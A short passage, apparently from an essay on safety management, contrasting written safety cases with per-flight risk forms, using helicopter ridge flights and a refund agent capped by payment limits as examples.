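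That could be worthwhile for a helicopter operation that might kill people, but not for a refund agent that can lose at most $37,000. Its department could write a few pages about the agent's worst hazards and rely on payment limits for the others.

A safety case also cannot fully replace a form, because a company cannot write a new argument every morning about the pilot's sleep and the wind. The company could use a safety case to decide whether to fly to ridges at all, and under what limits, then use a form with a ridge item to decide on each flight. The case would have to justify the form's points and cut-off for ridge flights, and the company would have to revise the case if mishaps on ridges didn't match the scores.
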